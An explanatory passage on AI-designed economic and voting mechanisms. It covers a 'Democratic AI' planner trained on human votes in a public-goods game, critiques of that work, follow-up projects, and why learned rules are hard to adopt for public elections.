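Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so people soon stop contributing and the fund collapses. If players are paid in proportion to the coins they put in, each coin returns 1.6, and everyone earns the most by contributing everything. But this widens the rich player's lead, which the poorer majority dislikes.

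The researchers trained their own rule in four steps:

1. People played the game under hand-made rules and voted on which they preferred.
2. Neural networks learned to imitate how these people contributed and voted.
3. Another network, the planner, divided the fund among the simulated players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes.
4. New groups of people played one game under the planner's rule and another under a rival rule, then voted for one of them.

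The planner's rule won more votes than the researchers' hand-made rules. It also beat rules set by human participants acting as planner. The planner largely followed the last column of the table, rewarding people for the share of their own coins they paid in. It also withheld money from players who contributed only a small share, which encouraged people to put in at least half. When all players started with the same number of coins, the planner overpaid generous contributors, presumably to teach people sooner that contributing paid off.

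This method aims for popularity among real people rather than strategyproofness. In the table's example, if everyone paid in all their coins under the last rule, each would receive 6.4 coins. A rich player who cared only about coins would keep their ten. The rule depends on players who also have other reasons to contribute, or who do not calculate so closely.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected to the name "Democratic AI". They see the study as a combination of experimental economics and machine learning, and argue that finding the most popular policy is only a small part of democracy, which also involves political leaders, organised groups and public debate. People may change their minds during a debate, whereas the planner takes their preferences as given. The critics also fear that such methods could shift power to the companies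 that own the data and computers. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, accept that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy and that majority rule can override legitimate minorities. In the game, for example, three of the four voters gain when the rule takes from the fourth.

Another weakness was that the simulated players had learned from people playing under other rules and might not behave like people under the new one. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later project, HCMD-zero, that starts with a random rule, lets people play and vote, trains an improved rule on imitations of them, and then tests that rule on new people. After about seven rounds of this, its rule was more popular than strong hand-made ones. In another trial, the planner trained with simulated players who kept adapting to its rule. The resulting rule encouraged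 contributions, even when new groups of people played for real rewards.

Rules designed without human participants can be odd. The AI Economist, a program that learned tax policy from simulated workers, set marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Tests with human volunteers were inconclusive.

### Why public elections are different

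An advertising platform can adopt a learned rule easily because one company owns the auction, can try the rule on 1 per cent of traffic, and can withdraw it the next day. It also has plenty of data. Curry and colleagues note that most work on neural mechanisms assumes at least hundreds of thousands of samples. Taobao can collect that many in minutes, whereas the United States has held 60 presidential elections since 1789, and its parties and voters have changed greatly in that time. A designer could simulate voters instead, but the choice of simulation can change which learned voting rule looks best.

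Election rules are also written into constitutions and statutes. Changing them usually takes a referendum or a vote by legislators who won their seats under the existing rule. In some countries the law demands simplicity. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without specialist knowledge. That case was about machines rather than voting rules, but a neural network that picks the winner would probably fail the same test. A computer-designed table of points that officials could apply by hand might pass.

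Similarly, Tacchetti and colleagues think a policy's legitimacy depends on its being transparent and interpretable. Koster and colleagues gave their planner no memory of earlier rounds, deliberately limiting its power so that they could describe and display its rule. Even in advertising, Kong and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the opacity of neural auctions hinders their adoption.

Training a public rule on people's votes would also give them a new reason to vote strategically. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will shape the rule may try to sway it, and that current methods do not guarantee protection against this. For example, a party could organise its supporters to vote against any trial rule that gives it fewer seats, whatever they thought of the rule.
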